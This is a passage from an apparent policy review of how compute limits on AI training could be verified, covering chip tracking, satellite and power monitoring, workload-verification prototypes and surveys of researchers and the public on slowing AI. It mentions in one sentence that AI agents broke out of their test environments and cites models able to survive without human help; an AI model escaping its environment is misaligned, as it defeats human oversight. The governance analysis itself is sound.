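A government that fears AI is more likely to hold back if it can check that its rivals are holding back too. Even imperfect verification can be useful. In one of the two-country examples above, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery passed about 26%.

Researchers have tested some verification tools in laboratories and tried to find data centres using public information. This work shows what an inspector could measure under good conditions, but it can't show how the tools would perform against a government determined to defeat them, because there is no agreement yet for anyone to break.

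Most of the research concerns chips because, as GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* explains, governments can detect large collections of them, measure their computing power and control who has access.

### What a verifier has to establish

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks. A verifier must establish that known facilities obey the limit, that new chips go only to known facilities, and that nobody has a hidden facility large enough to break the limit. All three are necessary, because even perfect inspection of every declared data centre wouldn't reveal an undeclared one.

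They compared eight proposals, including the Scher treaty, *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's essay and the Pause Button. The most widely shared measures were:

| Task | Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Check known facilities | On-site inspectors | 7 |
| | Surprise inspections | 6 |
| | Tamper-proof cameras | 5 |
| Follow new chips | Register of chip locations | 7 |
| | Tracking of chip production | 6 |
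| | Reports on the use of compute | 5 |
| Find hidden facilities | Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| | Monitoring of electricity use | 5 |
| | Protection for whistleblowers | 5 |

These researchers read one another's work, and Aaron Scher co-wrote two of the eight, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it would be among independent studies. The gaps are more informative. Aguirre's essay and the Pause Button paper include no way to find hidden facilities, although both proposals would depend on there being none.

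### Following the chips

Tracking new chips is the most promising part of verification because the supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of plants could count new AI chips as they were made and follow each one to a registered data centre. If tracking broke down, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

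Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch has identified facilities that hold only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. Governments could locate more, because Epoch looked only for large sites and used only public sources. A government could require owners to declare their chips and use sales records and intelligence agencies to check the declarations.

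Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, because the chips probably have many owners. If a million chips as fast as H100s were in one place, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 40 minutes at the speed Meta measured.

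If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began, because the hidden stock could not grow after that. The hidden chips could still become more dangerous as better methods made them more useful. If methods improved threefold a year, the rate MIRI cites, 10,000 hidden H100s could do three years from now what would take 270,000 today.

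### Why hidden facilities are the weak point

A lower compute limit makes all three tasks more expensive, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that only the search for hidden facilities becomes unworkable. Inspectors in a known data centre can monitor each chip, however low the limit is, and can have the power cut if they are still unsure what the chips are doing. A search depends on facilities looking different from their surroundings, but small facilities blend in and employ fewer people who might report them.

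Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10-megawatt figure from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four facilities are too few to establish a detection limit, and intelligence agencies may do much better than open research.

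Electricity records have a similar weakness. One 2023 estimate is that between 335 and 1,325 data centres are above 10 megawatts, few enough that inspectors could plausibly visit each one. Above 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings use electricity on a similar scale. Inspectors would also need electricity companies to cooperate, whereas a country can use its satellites without permission.

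How much this matters depends on the height of the cap. The table uses the speed per chip that Meta measured.

| Size of facility | Detection by satellite | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Reliable | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 H100s | About the limit | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Unreliable | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |

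A facility too small for satellites to find reliably would need about eight years to exceed Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, so satellites and production records could provide much of the enforcement. The same facility could exceed the 10^24 limit in the Scher treaty in three days. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore also relies on mandatory reporting, power monitoring, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and intelligence agencies.

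The satellite figures assume that nobody is trying to hide facilities. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They say the effect of deliberate hiding is very uncertain and needs more study. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after someone found a violation. An agreement could therefore fail for political reasons well before it failed for technical ones.

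### Auditing the use of compute

Satellite images can help an inspector estimate how many chips a building holds, but they don't show how the chips are used. Compliance with a cap on research compute depends entirely on that use, so auditors would have to work inside the companies to verify it.

Lifland says an auditor must check that the chips they can see are doing the work the company claims, and that the company has no other chips in use. This is the international problem on a smaller scale, and it is easier in some ways because a national government can demand a company's purchase records, rental contracts and electricity bills, and can punish its executives for lying.

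In Dean and Larsen's basic procedure, companies log and classify every job and publish the totals. In a supplement to their plan, Dean and Larsen argue that this procedure would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under competitive pressure would have strong reasons to exploit the procedure's weaknesses. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if the company tried to mislead them.

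The 6% is an estimate for a system that nobody has operated, and Dean and Larsen write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan. If the figure means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported spending 20% on capabilities research might be spending 26%. The cap would still achieve most of its purpose, since their example company starts at 66%. The same error would make a stricter limit ineffective. Lifland and colleagues' August proposal leaves at most 5% for training better models, so the error could exceed the whole allowance.

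### What works and what exists only on paper

To apply a cap on training, inspectors must be able to tell training from inference, preferably without reading a company's code or its customers' messages. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) is the clearest demonstration so far of how they could do this. Kimpson used a sensor outside an AI chip to make 23.4 hours of recordings of the electric current flowing into it while it was idle, training a model or running one. A program learned the patterns of current during permitted work (idling and inference) and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating.

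The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short recording segments that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These results are very good for a laboratory, but at a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. Inspectors would need a rule for combining alarms from many chips. The monitor also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that if the recording was corrupt, the monitor could miss hidden training and give no sign that anything was wrong, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording themselves.

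Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that the company developed for a different purpose. An AI company using it commits to a particular model and then produces a cryptographic proof that each answer came from that model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to verify pacing requirements. They could show that a data centre's declared answers came from an approved model, but an inspector would still have to establish that no chip was doing undeclared work.

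Other tools are at an earlier stage. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The system records network traffic and repeats some of the declared computation to see whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. Each device would compute a short code from the data passing through. An auditor could later ask for the original data and check that it produced the same code, so the operator could not substitute a different record. This proposal is still a design, and Amodo's single rack is far smaller than a site with hundreds of thousands of chips.

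Even accurate tools could cause disputes between hostile governments. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a cheater could pass off violations as malfunctions if inspectors were too forgiving. If inspectors treated every fault as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. Governments would need to test the equipment together beforehand and agree on how to investigate an alarm until they could attribute it to error or malice.

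Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and move to tamper-resistant monitoring built into the hardware once it exists. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools that would let them run safely are not ready. Inspectors can already confirm that a building has no power, but cutting the power also ends the owner's income from inference. The main benefit of better tools may therefore be to preserve that income during a pause.

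### Which limits are easiest to check

| Limit | What the verifier has to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to all training | No chip is training anything | Telling training from inference; finding hidden facilities |
| Training cap | No run exceeds the permitted total | Adding up related jobs; finding small facilities if the cap is low |
| Research compute cap | The purpose of every job | Judging purpose; finding chips the company has not declared |
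| Waiting period | Which model each research job uses, and when the company last changed it | Research done outside the company or with a rival's models |
| Unspecified promise to pause | Nothing definite | Nobody has agreed what would break the promise |

A complete halt to training is in one respect easier to verify than a cap. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that inspectors enforcing a halt only have to confirm that chips are running permitted models. A cap allows some training, so inspectors also have to measure how much takes place, which is harder. Lui warns against putting nearly all the effort into the easier task. This seems right, because a government that could verify only a total halt could not offer a rival a less strict agreement.

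A company could also try to stay under a training cap by dividing one run into several. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist considered what cloud providers could realistically observe about their customers' jobs and concluded that providers could probably detect this. That is encouraging for rented chips, but a developer that owns its data centres has no separate provider watching it, so an inspector would have to look for split runs.

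Verifying a research compute cap or a waiting period requires much more access, because auditors have to account for all of a company's compute and examine its internal jobs. An American regulator could obtain this access by law. An agreement with China would require each government to let the other's auditors examine its leading companies' research, or to trust reports it could not check. Both limits are therefore better suited to national law than to a treaty, at least for now.

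A promise to pause that doesn't specify what will stop is easy to make and impossible to verify. There is doubt, for example, over whether OpenAI really paused after GPT-4. Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would make it possible to confirm a slowdown was really happening and would bind every company at the same time. Such rules would first have to define the activity that stops.

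### How long verification will remain possible

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided to later. The paper lists 15 ways they could lose that ability and rates five as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new approaches to AI, the development of catastrophically dangerous models, the release of such models, and the release of models that can survive without human help. It rates four others as reversible, including governments refusing inspections.

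Barnett singles out four trends that could make restraint effectively impossible if they continue:

- AI chips are spreading to more owners and countries, through smuggling as well as legal sales.
- Companies and researchers keep publishing better ways to train a model across many small sites.
- AI companies are racing to automate AI research.
- Their models are becoming more capable and could soon be catastrophically dangerous.

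The last two would change what inspectors have to look for. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control where people run it as well as what they train. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Under Barnett's definition, a model that can automate AI research counts as dangerous because it could help build a more dangerous one.

Barnett gives no dates for these changes and says there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to recognise in advance a model that could drive AI research alone. One of these changes could be months away if Kokotajlo's median forecast of May 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher is right, but governments may have many years if the sceptics about automated research are right.

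That uncertainty makes the title's claim hard to test. Good evidence supports the direction of the trends, but Barnett doesn't measure how close any of them is to making verification fail. Some of the trends also work against each other. The number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast, but most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, where inspectors could find it.

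Barnett therefore recommends steps that would be useful under many policies and would not by themselves slow AI development. Governments would find existing stockpiles of chips, require new chips to report their location securely, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. They would also pay for monitoring tools that could withstand attack by a state, since the present ones are prototypes and demonstrations. Location reporting would give governments lasting control over privately owned chips, and this loss of liberty is a greater drawback than the expense.

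The hardest step is persuading rival governments to let inspectors in. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. That precedent suggests that rivals might accept inspections of declared sites, but it is less helpful for military data centres and secret research programmes, which a government may refuse to open even if it is complying with the limit.

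## Surveys of signatories, researchers and the public

A government that wanted to cap its companies' research, or open their data centres to foreign inspectors, would need its public to accept the policy. Surveys and interviews give some idea of whether people would. However, the answers depend a good deal on how the questions are worded, and they may differ from what people would accept once a law had burdened them.

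### Why people signed the March 2023 letter

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter, which called for a six-month pause, what they had meant by signing it. They emailed 143 people, mostly the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and others connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories, mainly in April and May 2023.

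Almost none of the signatories had much hope that the letter would lead to a pause. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a research firm, doubted that any signatory really expected one. Some did want a pause, such as Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, who thought it would be wise to step back and let everybody breathe. Others signed despite objecting to most of the text, including the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who "disagreed with almost every line." A large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter.

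The signatories who replied had signed the letter mostly to draw attention to their concerns. Some wanted regulators to act, some wanted the public to notice, and Reiner hoped the letter would help companies justify being cautious. All of them were unhappy with the speed of AI development, but their worries ranged from disinformation and fraud to lost jobs and models that nobody understood.

They agreed even less about remedies. Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong rules for industry that did not restrict research. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody could safely build anything more powerful than GPT-4, and would give up powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Benjamin Rosman, a professor of computer science, came closest to proposing a compute cap when he suggested a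 rule against training models above a certain size in some domains.

This was a paper for a university course, and about three-quarters of the people emailed for it did not contribute. Signatories who agree to discuss their signature may also have more mixed feelings about it than those who don't. The finding is fairly convincing for the early, expert signatories, but it provides little evidence about the tens of thousands who signed later.

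### What employees added to their signatures

The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter could add a public comment in a personal capacity. On the first day, 70 of the 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did so, and they were not a typical 70. About 7% of the people who signed by name left a comment, compared with 2% of those who signed anonymously. The rate also varied by employer:

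| Employer | Signatories | Comments | Share who commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 62 | 14 | 23% |
| Google | 191 | 16 | 8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 15 | 5% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 22 | 4% |

The comments overrepresent Meta's employees and underrepresent people who kept their names off the list. Meta's employees may have felt more need to explain themselves because their company had not endorsed the letter.

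Fewer than ten of the 70 plainly call for a slowdown. Most ask for the option of one, or for coordination and oversight in general. David Clyde, who works on pre-training at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its edge and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean directing more research and development at safety, not doing less of it.

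None of the comments mentions compute. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, warned against "arbitrary thresholds" that miss the real risk and stifle innovation. That complaint could easily apply to a fixed FLOP limit, although Song did not mention one.

### What AI researchers want

Signatories select themselves, so a survey of the whole field is a better guide to what researchers think. The largest such survey to ask about the speed of AI progress, conducted by AI Impacts in October 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. It covered 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the results, includes a question about which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed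 would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred speed | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Same as now | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Seven months after the pause letter, 35% of researchers preferred slower AI progress and 38% preferred faster. The question told them to assume that everyone would slow down together, which removed the best-known objection to slowing down, that a rival would race ahead. In response to another question, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Many researchers evidently saw no conflict between more safety work and the same or faster progress.

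Opinion may have shifted considerably since then. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A shift would not be surprising after a summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. However, the new figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 35%, because the 2023 question covered all AI progress, while the new figure covers only frontier development and combines researchers who would slow it with those who would stop it.

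Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

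In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers' agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3.2. A survey's overall results can therefore vary considerably with how many safety researchers take part.

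In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to favour developing it fast.

### How wording moves an answer

AI Impacts also ran what amounts to an experiment on its own questions. It asked different respondents for the probability of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, in slightly different words:

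| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Extinction through loss of control of advanced AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to picture. If a few words can change the answers of people who publish AI research this much, pollsters should expect at least as large an effect on the public.

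UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concluded that existential threats were not their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry more about disinformation. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other danger listed.

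### What the American public says

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) answered "too fast".

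*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll that came from outside the campaigns. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. The poll also asked about aims that a slowdown might harm. Most adults rated economic growth as extremely or very important, about half said the same of innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

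Respondents rated each aim separately, so nobody had to choose between them. If 48% rated competition with China as highly important, anywhere from 12% to 48% of adults could both hold that view and think AI is moving too fast, and the published totals don't narrow that range. People who hold both views would find a slowdown by the United States alone hardest to accept.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a poll published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A poll that combined "slow" and "stop" into one answer would not have shown this preference.

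In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which is campaigning for a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. The result matters to the institute's statement, which makes strong public support a condition for lifting the ban. But the 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe with people who never would, and "proven safe" is an easy standard to support when the question mentions no downside to requiring it.

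Fear of AI does not stop people from using it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025. Of these, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced to control. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

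### The missing question about compute

None of these surveys asked whether governments should limit training compute to a particular number of FLOP. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of American attitudes, came closest. Its respondents rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with "a global ban on data centers" large enough to train AI smarter than humans.

This is close to a compute cap in spirit, but it leaves out the difficult part, which is where to set the limit. Nobody knows what size of data centre would be large enough, so two people who agreed might have had in mind limits differing by a factor of a thousand, as the limits in the treaty proposals do. The researchers also averaged this answer with answers about banning smarter-than-human AI and sentient machines. Averaging is reasonable for measuring a general attitude, but the combined score does not measure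 how many people would support limits on data centres alone.

They worded their questions more carefully than most. They asked people to rate both their support for and their opposition to government regulation that would slow AI down, then reversed the opposition scores. This helps because some people tend to agree with any statement they read in a survey.

### From "too fast" to a law

A person can think AI is moving too fast for reasons that a training cap would not address. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, feared that self-driving trucks would take his job. The campaigners' proposals mostly exempt narrow systems like these, so a cap on frontier training might not help him. Someone who objects to data centres might want fewer of them, regardless of what companies train there. Both could answer "too fast", but a legislator could not tell from that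 answer whether they support a compute cap.

Any limit would also give somebody new powers. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. Some of these people would welcome a strict law, while others might not want the present government to decide which models a company may train. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. However, someone who expects regulators to fall behind may still want them to regulate AI.

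During a campaign, opponents would also describe the drawbacks of a limit. The AI Policy Institute, which surveys voters, sums up their case in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) as lost economic gains and strategic ground ceded to China. A useful poll would present that case alongside the argument for a specific limit. It could ask whether a company should have to wait 90 days before using a new model for AI research, who should enforce the wait, and whether respondents would answer differently if Chinese companies did not have to wait.

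An international limit would also need support in China, which these American polls cannot measure. Finke suggests first asking AI specialists in both countries what they see as the main risks and which ways to address them are most promising. Finke expects contradictory answers and no clear majority for now, but thinks such a survey could reveal unexpected agreement across the two countries.
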